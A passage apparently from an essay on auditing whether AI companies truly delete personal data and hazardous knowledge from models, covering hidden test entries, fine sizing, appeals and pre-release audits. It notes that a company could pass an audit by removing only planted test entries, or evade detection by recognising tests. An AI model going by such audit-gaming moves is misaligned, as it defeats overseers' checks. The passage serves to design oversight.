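The remedy should depend on the cause. In the patient case, the company has to find and process every request that arrived by post, including those from real people. The 35 hidden numbers are more serious because they cast doubt on every deletion that used the same method. Removing only the invented patients' numbers would fix the test result but leave the real patients exposed. The company could filter its outputs while it retrains the model, but the filter should not count as the repair.

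The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what the company saves by neglecting deletions. If it saves $2 million and the auditor has a 79% chance of catching it, the fine needs to exceed about $2.5 million (2/0.79). A company that recognises more of the tests is less likely to be caught, so the fine would have to be higher.

Weng and colleagues cite statements by the FTC and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that complying with a deletion request requires retraining the model or deleting it. Regulators have not always insisted on this, and ordering a company to destroy a model over six lost letters would be disproportionate. Such an order makes more sense after repeated failures, or when the company cannot show that any method short of retraining works.

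The company should be able to appeal. The auditor can open the disputed entries on its sealed list, and a second laboratory can repeat the tests on the same version of the model.

For hazardous knowledge, the audit should take place before the model is released. If the model fails, the laboratory can delay the release, or keep the model on its own servers without offering fine-tuning, while it works on the problem. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
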